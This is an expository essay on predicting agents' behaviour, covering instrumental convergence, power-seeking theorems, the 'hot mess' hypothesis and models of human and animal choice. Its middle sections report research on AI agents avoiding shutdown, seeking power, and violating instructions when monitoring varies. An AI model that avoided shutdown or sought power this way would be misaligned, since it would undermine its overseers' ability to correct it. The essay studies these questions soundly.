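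A group's decision can depend on whether its members share their evidence before they vote. Suppose two partners are considering opening a second shop. One wants the firm to grow and is 90% sure the shop will succeed. The other wants the firm to close and is 90% sure the shop will fail. Each counts the outcome they want as +1 and the other as −1, and opening the shop counts as −0.1 for each of them. Both expect a gain of 0.7, so they vote unanimously to open it. If they first share their evidence and settle on a 50% chance of success, both expect a loss of 0.1 and vote unanimously against it. Someone who knew everything else about the partners, but not whether they talk before voting, could not predict what the firm will do.

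A model of an ant colony mainly has to include the scouts' standards, how recruitment depends on a nest site's quality, and the number of ants that triggers the move. A model of a firm has to include who decides which questions, who reports to them, and what the reports leave out. It also has to include members' incentives, because members may misreport what they know to get what they want.

Engineers can already build AI systems with this structure. In *MyAG* (2026), a framework for systems based on language models, an agent system can be a component of a larger one. One subsystem might find a paper on the web and another might analyse it, each with its own tools, even if both use the same language model. But a framework for connecting agents does not predict how the combination will behave. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats delegation as the way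 agents combine, and leaves open what has to carry over when one agent passes a goal to another. Its candidates include the first agent's authority, budget and constraints, a record of where information came from, and the power to cancel the task. Until designers specify these, a good model of each AI agent will not be enough to predict how the system will behave.

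## What can be predicted about an agent whose goals are unknown?

An observer may be able to predict some things about a new kind of agent without knowing its goals or having any record of its choices. For example, someone who has no idea what a company makes can expect it to want cash, because cash helps with making almost anything. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents in general will tend to favour some of the same means, whatever their final goals.

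Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same means. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known statement of it in 2012. Bostrom listed five shared means: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. He also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so an AI's motives could be less human than a space alien's. If both claims are right, the shared means are among the few things anyone could predict about an AI whose goals are unknown. The same model would then apply to different agents without being refitted to each one.

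### One room or three

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where the agent will stay for good. The right door leads to a hallway with three rooms, and the agent can settle in whichever it likes. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes treats the rewards of the four rooms as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have zero probability and each room is equally likely to be the best, so the best room is behind the right door with probability 3/4. With a thousand rooms off the hallway, the probability would be about 99.9%.

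In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a more general result that does not require independent draws. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If the four rooms have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 is behind the left door in 6 and behind the right door in 18.

Their main theorem covers agents that have finitely many possible states, always see the current one, and maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The environment must also have a symmetry in which swapping the labels of some states turns one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set. Neither set may overlap with the other outcomes that matter. For any reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards across the states then favour ending up in the larger set as in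 the smaller one. A switched-off machine stays in one state for ever, while a running machine can usually settle in many, so most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as an agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the total discounted reward that a perfect agent with reward function $R$ would collect from state $s$ onwards, and $\gamma$ is its discount factor. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the room on the left has a power of 0.5. The hallway has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

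The tendency depends on foresight. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare the left room with the hallway itself, and would be equally likely to prefer either. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking power is suboptimal for most reward functions. This is possible because a state's power is an average over reward functions, and a state with a high average need not be the best one for most of them.

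### Imperfect agents

Few real agents are optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument still works if changing the settings of an agent's decision procedure can redirect the agent. Suppose each combination of settings that sends the agent to the left room can be rearranged in three ways that send it to the right room, and no two rearrangements ever produce the same combination. Then at least three times as many combinations send it right as left.

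An agent that picks the room with the highest reward meets this condition, since swapping the left room's reward with that of any other room redirects it. So does an agent that picks the room with the lowest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour cannot distinguish a rational agent from an anti-rational one with the opposite tastes, but an observer does not need to distinguish them here, because both choose the right door in three quarters of arrangements. An agent that takes the left door out of habit, whatever the rewards, does not meet the condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

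### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom conflates: that resources, technology and the like would be useful to an agent that had them, and that the agent will rationally pursue them. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their ends, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the delivery.

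Thorstad draws the same distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that real agents have several goals and won't always pursue one at the expense of all the others. For example, a robot that could use more electricity may also care about not leaving a hospital without power.

Gallow then asks what can be predicted about an agent if its desires really are random. The model assigns each complete way the world could be a number for how much the agent wants it, and spreads probabilities over all such assignments. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. So no choice is certain, but some may be more likely than others.

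Gallow finds that an agent whose goals are unknown is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, that preserve its desires, and that give it more choices later. "More likely" means only that an action has a better than $1/n$ chance of being chosen when there are $n$ options, so an action with a 30% chance out of four would count. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. The first and third biases can conflict, because when an action gives the agent more choices later, more plans begin with it, but its outcome is also less predictable. In answers to readers, Gallow says it is hard to know which bias will be stronger in a particular decision.

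Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

A defender of convergence might reply that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent agent, so it would pursue more of what is useful. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. The better reply, as Gallow agrees, is to reject the model's probability distribution over desires, but the defender then has to propose and justify another.

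Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position in between, finding some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals. But the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a fleet of ships gives a trader more power than a laboratory does, but a chemist gets more from the laboratory. The claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such power would include both the ships and the laboratory, so the ranking would no longer depend on the agent's goal.

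### A count is not a forecast

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to stop when asked, and gives stopping a reward of 10 and three other end states a reward of 0 each. There are four ways to arrange these rewards, and three favour not stopping. Turner and colleagues' theorem is correct about this case, but a good forecaster would predict that the robot stops, because the engineer did not assign the rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't favour seeking power.

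The count also depends on which outcomes we treat as distinct. If the three rooms off the hallway differ only in paint colour, and the agent does not care about colour, their rewards are always equal and the probability of choosing the right door drops from 3/4 to 1/2. Counting the rooms separately would be the same mistake as counting a red bus and a blue bus as separate alternatives to a train when applying Luce's rule.

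Counting possible minds instead of possible goals can even lead to the opposite conclusion. The forum post *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that most possible minds do nothing even remotely useful, and that a mind picked at random from the useful ones would probably do only what was needed to be selected.

A more promising approach is to count only the goals that training could have produced. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Suppose a robot never had the option of shutting down during training. Many reward functions fit its training equally well but differ in how much they reward shutdown. For each one that favours shutdown, Krakovna and Kramár swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the robot could keep returning to. The swap leaves the training rewards unchanged, but a sufficiently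 patient robot would now avoid shutdown, because it can repeatedly collect the reward that shutdown used to give. Under their assumptions, the power-seeking results therefore apply to trained agents in new situations.

This is a better argument than a count over all goals, but it still depends on an assumption about how training selects among the goals that fit. Training might favour simple goals or goals like those in human writing. Turner and Tadepalli also warn that a reward function may not describe a trained agent's goals at all. Rewards change a network during training, but this doesn't ensure the network will pursue reward elsewhere.

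Animals are weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Nearly all of them avoid death, as instrumental convergence would predict, but evolution favours a fear of death directly, so an animal need not work out that survival serves its other goals. The prediction fails where evolution favours something else, as in salmon that breed once and die. A biologist who knows what selection favoured can predict both cases.

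### The hot mess hypothesis

These arguments also assume that an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Small errors compound over a long series of steps, so a prediction that an error-prone agent would accumulate power would often be wrong, even if power would help the agent achieve its goal.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspects that greater intelligence makes this problem worse. According to the *hot mess theory of intelligence*, more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Pursuing a single well-defined goal constrains behaviour very strongly, and Sohl-Dickstein expects this constraint to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex.

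The first evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, and this trend held separately for living creatures, AI models and organisations. But a few people's impressions are a poor measure of an entity's coherence, and people may know more about the inconsistencies of intelligent entities. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub objects that coherence is the wrong thing to ask about, and that a system's influence on its environment matters more.

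Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced impressions with measurements. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the target, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, for a model that always picks the same wrong answer, to 1, for a model whose answers scatter around the right one.

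The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about the models' attitudes to matters such as being disconnected. Their main findings were these:

- *Length.* Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.
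- *Size.* Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones their errors tended to be more incoherent, though this trend was noisy.
- *Imitating an optimiser.* The researchers trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.
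- *Averaging.* With 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini, averaging a group of answers divided the variance by the size of the group and left the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it cannot undo its first attempt.

The measure is easy to misread, as a single software test shows:

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
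|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On a single test, the incoherence score always equals the chance of passing, so a model that improves from 20% to 90% looks far more incoherent. The link is looser over many tests, since a model that always fails the same ten and passes the rest scores 0. A critic argues more generally in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a model that almost never errs can score close to 1, while a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. The critic also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as coherent as smaller models', and that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a wrong goal.

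One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of this, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and the effect of length as their most robust finding. The problem with the table does not explain the effect of length, because the long and short attempts were about equally accurate.

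Hägele and colleagues also expect incoherence on theoretical grounds, because systems that optimise a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. The critic replies that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and developers have built those. Hägele and colleagues repeat the other side's mistake of treating a count of possibilities as a forecast. Training does not pick systems at random, and developers train models to complete long tasks.

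### Longer tasks and measured choices

Models have become much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, but the increase is still large. Small gains in reliability can produce such an increase. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time instead of 99% is more than twice as likely to complete 100 steps without an error.

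This is compatible with the finding about length, because METR measures how often models fail and Hägele and colleagues measure how consistent the failures are. How often a model fails matters more for predicting what a capable agent will achieve. Hägele and colleagues also note that a consistent error could come from the training objective itself. They expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve and the other errors shrink.

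More direct evidence comes from tests of whether models adopt the means that the convergence thesis predicts. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks in which violating an instruction would serve certain goals better than following it. They varied, among other things, the stakes, the clarity of the instructions, whether anyone was monitoring, and whether an honest route was open. Such violations were rare across 1,680 runs, but most models committed some. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) cautions that a score on this kind of behavioural test does not show that a model has a corresponding internal goal or would behave the same way in other contexts.

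The violations were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two of the ten models accounted for 66.3% of them, and three of the tasks accounted for 84.9%. The model and the task would therefore be better predictors of where the next violation will occur than the general thesis that different goals favour the same means.

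## Can a model trained on behaviour do the work of a theory?

If details of the particular agent and task predict behaviour better than a general thesis does, a forecaster could stop looking for a compact theory and instead train one large neural network on records of what many agents did. The network would then predict what the next agent will do. The forecaster wouldn't have to decide in advance whether the agents have utility functions or habits, or whether thinking takes them time or effort.

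### Learning an agent's character

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), an early example from DeepMind, trained an observer network to predict how artificial agents move around small grids. One part of the network turns an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers describing its character. Another summarises the current episode so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict the next move. The paper calls the network's fixed weights a "general theory of mind" because they hold what the training agents have in common. It calls the list of numbers an "agent-specific theory of mind".

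Their simplest experiment shows how much predictions depend on the general part. Each agent chose among five actions at random, with its own fixed probabilities. In one population, most agents strongly favoured a single action, while in another they mixed their actions. After a new agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will move left again if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. The trained networks came close to the ideal predictions for their own population and did worse on others. A network trained on both populations learned to expect agents of both kinds.

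In later experiments the agents had favourite objects. If an agent had walked a long way to reach one object, the network predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, the prediction was less certain. The network also learned to predict agents' mistakes. When an object moved out of an agent's sight, the network mostly predicted that the agent would act as if the object had not moved, even though the network received the new position. It also separated one group of agents into those that followed walls on the right and those that followed walls on the left, a difference the researchers had not known about.

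### One model for 160 experiments

Centaur applies the same idea to people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) first wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as ordinary text. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in tasks involving gambling, memory, learning and planning. Each text gives the instructions and then one person's whole session, choice by choice.

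The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept its original parameters fixed and trained additional ones, about 0.15% as many. That is still roughly 100 million parameters, compared with one in Liang's equation for gambles. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They held back 10% of the participants in each experiment for testing, along with several whole experiments. Each percentage below is the geometric average of the probabilities that a model gave to the choices people actually made, calculated from the reported scores.

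| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A task with three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Where the researchers had built a specialised model for a familiar experiment, Centaur beat it in all but one case. The cover-story test kept the same underlying task but had people ride magic carpets instead of flying spaceships to other planets. The three-option test is harder for a specialised model, since the researchers had fitted its parameters to a version with two options. The specialised model did little better there than guessing, which would score 33%. Psych-101 contains no logical reasoning problems, so Centaur's gain over Llama on the logical reasoning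 test is the best evidence that it learned something about people that carries over to a different kind of task. Centaur also did well in six other new experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. A smaller version, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, transferred less reliably, which suggests that much of the transfer comes from what the base model had already learned.

The comparison between Centaur and the specialised cognitive models was uneven. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, so a cautious person and a reckless one were modelled with the same attitude to risk. The model's estimates of each option could still change with experience. Centaur's input included each person's earlier choices, so its predictions could also adjust to that person's habits. Some of its lead may come from this adjustment rather than from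 a better account of how people choose. Fitting the cognitive models to each person's early choices would show how much.

### Does Centaur use the task?

A more serious worry is that Centaur may predict choices without using the information that people used. When critics removed crucial information about the tasks from its prompts, it still generally predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did. This is possible because people's earlier choices help predict their later ones. Someone who has pressed the left key eight times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the keys do. A predictor that relied on such patterns could do very well, but it might keep predicting the old behaviour after an experimenter reversed the instructions and people changed what they did.

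The original paper contains some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur by itself in three experiments, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. In one gambling task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. We would not expect a system that only continued patterns in its own choices to earn as much as people. But a model can use rewards in one task and rely on shortcuts in another, so this result does not show how Centaur made its predictions in other tasks.

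Good predictions also wouldn't show that Centaur works as a mind does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour implies sharing its mechanisms. One obvious difference is that Centaur has access to the exact text of a session of up to about 32,000 tokens, whereas a person has to remember it.

Binz and colleagues offer evidence from inside the network. Fine-tuning made its internal activity better at predicting brain scans of 94 people performing a planning task, although the training used no brain data. In a second test, with people reading sentences, the improvement was barely significant (p = 0.045). Such correlations show that the network and the brain carry some of the same information, but the two could still use quite different procedures. Binz and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than some of their critics imply, since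 they leave turning the model into a unified theory of cognition to future research.

### Using the predictor to find a theory

Comparing a simple theory with Centaur can also show how much the theory is missing. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, had approved them. Binz and colleagues gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, and asked for an explanation. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more approvals and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This explanation fitted the data better than the theories in the original study but much worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better.

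The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the new rule did not. In these, people had chosen a product with fewer approvals but the support of a more reliable expert. So they replaced the strict rule with a blend:

$$V = \sigma\,(x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 0.25x_3 + 0.125x_4) + (1-\sigma)(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4)$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if expert $i$ approves and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ measures how much the person favours the more reliable experts. If only the best expert approves product A, its value is 1. If the second and third experts approve product B, its value is $2 - 1.25\sigma$. People with $\sigma$ above 0.8 will therefore tend to choose A, and those below 0.8 will tend to choose B. The blend, which fits only $\sigma$ and a noise parameter for each person, scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

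In this case, the large model mainly helped by estimating how predictable the choices were. Researchers need that estimate to calculate a theory's completeness. They usually need a large dataset for each experiment to get it, but fewer than 100 people had taken part in this one.

### What does extra flexibility buy?

An earlier project, *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021), measured the gain from each relaxation of a theory separately. Its dataset contains choices on 9,831 different pairs of gambles, while the largest previous dataset had fewer than 300 pairs.

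They started with expected utility, but let a neural network find the best utility function $u$ instead of choosing a formula themselves. They then allowed a second learned function, $w$, to distort the probabilities, as prospect theory does, so that a gamble's value became

$$V = \sum_i u(x_i)\,w(p_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a payoff and $p_i$ its probability. At the other extreme, an unconstrained network received all the payoffs and probabilities of both gambles and could combine them in any way. The scores below are the share of new problems in which a model favoured the same gamble as most people did.

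| Model | What it can represent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility function and any distortion of probability | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two of each function, blended according to both gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any relation between the gambles and the choice | 84.81% |

The unconstrained model improved on expected utility by only 3.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other, which the first two models don't allow. The fixed utility function that expected utility requires therefore makes systematic errors, but it still correctly predicts the more popular gamble four times out of five.

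An unconstrained network needs a lot of data, because with few examples it easily fits noise instead of real patterns. On datasets of the size earlier researchers used, theories devised by people did better than the learned models. The network also doesn't show why one gamble affects the value of the other.

Peterson and colleagues recovered about four fifths of the improvement with the mixture model, which is much easier to interpret. It blends two utility functions, one that treats gains and losses alike and one that gives losses more weight. It also blends two probability functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that exaggerates small ones. Two small networks set the proportions of each blend, mainly according to the size and spread of the payoffs. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model uses a fixed probability of error instead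 of this calculation. The result can be read as a claim that people show loss aversion in some kinds of problem and not in others, which other researchers can test.

All of these choices came from people, so the scores do not show whether the same mixture would describe a pigeon.

### Programs for people, rats, flies and monkeys

The best evidence on several species comes from searches for short computer programs. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used language models to write programs that predict how humans, rats and fruit flies learn from rewards. Each program predicts the next choice from the previous choice, its reward and what it has stored in memory. The search scores each program against real behaviour, and a language model edits the better ones to produce new candidates. For all three species, the search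 found programs that predicted behaviour better than the best existing models.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, added monkeys and a second rat experiment, and searched for programs that were simple as well as accurate. The most accurate programs gave the real choices a higher average probability than the hand-made models did, by 5.8 percentage points for humans, 1.4 in the second rat experiment and about 0.5 in each of the others. Overall, they predicted about as well as large neural networks. But by a standard estimate, they took almost 13 times as much effort to understand as the hand-made models.

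The researchers therefore ran a second search for the simplest programs that kept at least 50%, 75% or 90% of the improvement. The simplest ones took about 59% as much effort as the hand-made models and fitted on one page. Of 58 programs at all levels of complexity, 54 predicted new subjects' behaviour significantly better than the hand-made models.

The programs found for each experiment had distinctive parts:

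| Experiment | Distinctive parts of the programs |
|---|---|
| Humans choosing among four keys for points | The latest reward replaces the old estimate for a key, while the estimates for the other keys drift towards the recent average reward |
| Rats choosing between two ports | Several learning systems that influence one another |
| Flies choosing between two odours | A learning rate that changes with recent choices and rewards |
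| Monkeys choosing among three pictures, with new ones appearing | A record of novelty separate from expected reward, and more random choice when the options seem similar |
| Rats whose choices lead to rewards through an intermediate step | A calculation of where each choice leads, with gradual forgetting |

The human program makes the surprising prediction that an earlier high reward from a key can count against choosing it again. Suppose someone presses a key twice and gets 80 points, then 40. A standard learning model that starts at 50 and moves halfway towards each reward estimates the key's value at 65 and then 52.5, so the 80 still counts in the key's favour. The new program's estimate is 40, and the 80 counts against the key because it raised the recent average and with it the estimates for the other keys. Kasenberg and colleagues went back to the data and found that, as predicted,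 a high reward on the last press made people more likely to repeat it, while earlier high rewards made them more likely to switch.

Some features did recur across experiments. Programs for several experiments stored more variables than the older models, and adjusted their learning rates or the randomness of their choices as conditions changed. In both rat experiments, the programs kept a separate value for each option instead of a single preference between the two. All the programs updated a memory after each reward and converted it into choice probabilities, but the researchers built that outline into the search. The language model's instructions also sometimes suggested ideas from the literature, so familiar features may recur because scientists have often written about them.

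The programs for the different datasets share some features, but they differ in more than their parameters. Kasenberg and colleagues call them "quite different" and suggest that apparently similar tasks may draw on different mental procedures. This counts against a detailed generic model of learning, but not decisively, because the tasks differed as well as the species. People could win from 1 to 100 points, while the rats, flies and monkeys either got a reward or did not. The two rat experiments also produced different programs. To separate the effects of species and task, researchers would have to give several species tasks as similar as possible, then test whether one species' program predicts the others' behaviour once its parameters are refitted.

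A more abstract model form might also suit several species better than any detailed program. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that networks with only one to four units often predict the choices of individual animals and people better than classical models. The same form covers all the subjects, but each network learns its own rule, so two networks of equal size can describe quite different ways of learning.

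### From new people to new kinds of agents

Most of these tests applied a model to new people or new tasks. Applying one to a new kind of agent is harder, and Centaur has only one result of this sort. In the original experiment, participants watched economic games and predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial agent. In the participant's role, Centaur correctly predicted the people's moves 64% of the time and the artificial agents' moves 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues count the lower accuracy on artificial agents as a success, because Centaur is meant to imitate human participants and they had shown the same pattern.

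Centaur therefore predicts behaviour across many tasks, but only for humans, and mostly for people from rich Western countries, as its makers acknowledge. Someone could write out a rat's session as text and add it to the training data, along with data from flies and language models. The enlarged model might then learn to recognise from a few choices which kind of agent it was predicting, like the observer network that trained on two populations. That would be useful, but it would not show that the agents have anything in common, because a network with 100 million adjustable numbers could hold one model for rats and another for flies. To test for common structure, researchers could leave out one kind of agent, such as monkeys, and check whether training on the others reduced the amount of monkey data needed for good predictions.

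Models with few parameters can be easier to apply to different kinds of agents. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* fits language models' choices with a type of learning model that psychologists often use for people. A parameter $\omega$ sets how much a reward is judged against the alternative on the same trial rather than against all the rewards so far. Suppose rewards have ranged from 0 to 100 and $\omega = 0.5$. A reward of 30 next to one of 10 then has a value of $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$, where 0.3 is its position in the range and 1 marks it as the better of the two. A reward of 90 next to one of 100 has a value of $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.45$. A researcher can fit $\omega$ to a person and to a language model and compare the two numbers directly, which nobody can do with the weights of two large networks.

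### Predictions without goals

Even a perfect Centaur would only copy people's policies, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a policy does not reveal what anyone wants. A copy could still help with part of the problem. An experimenter could use it to simulate thousands of lunches, swapping the plates each time, to find out whether the cake-eater likes cake or just reaches to the left. The answer would be only as reliable as the copy's predictions about lunches no one has observed.

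The observer network of Rabinowitz and colleagues placed agents with the same favourite object close together in its descriptions of character, but the researchers could interpret these clusters only because they had set the agents' rewards themselves. Some agents were blind and could not show their preferences in their behaviour, so the network's descriptions of them contained no information about their favourite object. The researchers also trained a version to predict agents' beliefs, but they had to supply those beliefs during training, and they accept that an observer in the real world would not have access to them.

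A program's parts are easier to examine, but names such as "learning rate" prove little, because the search that wrote the programs also chose the names. Kasenberg and colleagues also warn that a program may not match what happens in the brain. A readable program does, however, provide a specific hypothesis about goals. The older model of the monkeys treats novelty as a bonus added to a new picture's expected reward, so interest in the picture fades at the same rate as any other expectation. In the new programs, novelty attracts monkeys separately from reward. The older model underestimated how strongly the monkeys preferred new pictures at first, which favours the new account. The new account also predicts that researchers will find separate signals for novelty and reward in the monkeys' brains.

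## Should we expect one theory or many?

A large network can predict the behavior of rats, flies and people without anyone learning whether the three have anything in common. Researchers who want a theory still have to decide what kind to look for. In agent foundations, people often argue for a new general theory by saying "we are confused about agency". They usually mean that nobody has the right basic concepts yet, and they argue that AI development should therefore be delayed until mathematicians find them.

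The LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* disputes the slogan in its title. Its author gives about a 65% chance that the slogan wrongly describes what people know. Statisticians, economists, game theorists and computer scientists have all studied agents, and they share powerful concepts such as probability. The author thinks agency is like life. Living things evolve, carry genetic information in DNA and obey the laws of thermodynamics, yet they survive by a huge variety of mechanisms. Agents may likewise solve common problems under common limits without any short theory explaining how they all work.

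The author accepts expected utility theory as an account of ideal agents but doubts whether one theory can describe *bounded* agents, whose time, memory and computing power are limited. One reason is that agents invent theories. A chess player who has studied an opening will follow it, so predicting her moves requires knowing the opening too. A complete theory of agents would have to keep incorporating whatever agents learn, and it is hard to say where its core would end.

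A commenter replied with the example of a laptop's operating system. It needs separate code for the keyboard, the screen and the wifi, and no insight will remove that detail. But someone who knows its layers and languages understands it far better than someone who sees only machine code. The reply is good on understanding but weaker on prediction, because an engineer who wants to know what the wifi will do still has to read the wifi code.

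### Einstein and Darwin

Both sides appeal to the history of science. One commenter compared expected utility theory to physics before Einstein, arguing that the theory has anomalies and that researchers should treat the clearest ones as clues to a better framework. When the author objected, the commenter accepted that this argument assumes a clean theory of bounded agents exists.

Another commenter proposed a test for such a theory of bounded agents. It should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the agents' limits disappear, much as Einstein's equations turn into Newton's at low speeds. The author replied that this test describes what a clean theory would look like if one existed, but doesn't show that one does.

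The test is also too easy to pass. The Boltzmann formula approaches perfect maximisation as $\beta$ grows, but so does a rule that has the agent choose at random with probability $1/b$ and otherwise take the best option, as $b$ grows. The two rules give the same predictions only for ideal agents. A Boltzmann agent rarely makes large mistakes, while an agent following the other rule makes them as often as small ones.

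Departures from expected utility are less helpful in finding a single theory than the anomalies physicists had. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and general relativity predicts that amount without adjustable parameters. Departures from expected utility vary with the task and the species. The decoy effect, for example, was unreliable in people and reversed in hummingbirds. A single theory would have to explain that variation as well as the departures. This favours many models, though not decisively, because tides, comets and falling apples also looked like separate subjects before Newton explained them with one theory.

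A third commenter used the author's own comparison as an objection, pointing out that biologists before Darwin also had many shared concepts and well-described mechanisms, and could have concluded that life was simply intricate. The author answered that biologists then had no good account of where species come from, while current theories of agency are probably more formal and more unified than biology was in 1800. The author added that Lamarck, who had a partly correct explanation of adaptation, was Darwin's contemporary, so the period of real confusion was short.

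A field can already have a unifying explanation when a deeper theory is still to be found. Lamarck published his main work on evolution in 1809, fifty years before *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859. In between, naturalists had a unifying explanation of adaptation available, and it was mostly wrong. A biologist in 1840 who took the existing concepts as a sign that no deeper theory remained would have been mistaken, and we could be making the same mistake about agency.

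In 1862 Darwin described an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube almost a foot long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue to match must live there. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. Darwin could not have made this prediction from the theory of natural selection alone, because he also needed to measure the flower. A comparable theory of agency might explain why agents differ so much and still predict nothing about a particular agent until someone had measured its circumstances.

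### Building one agent and predicting them all

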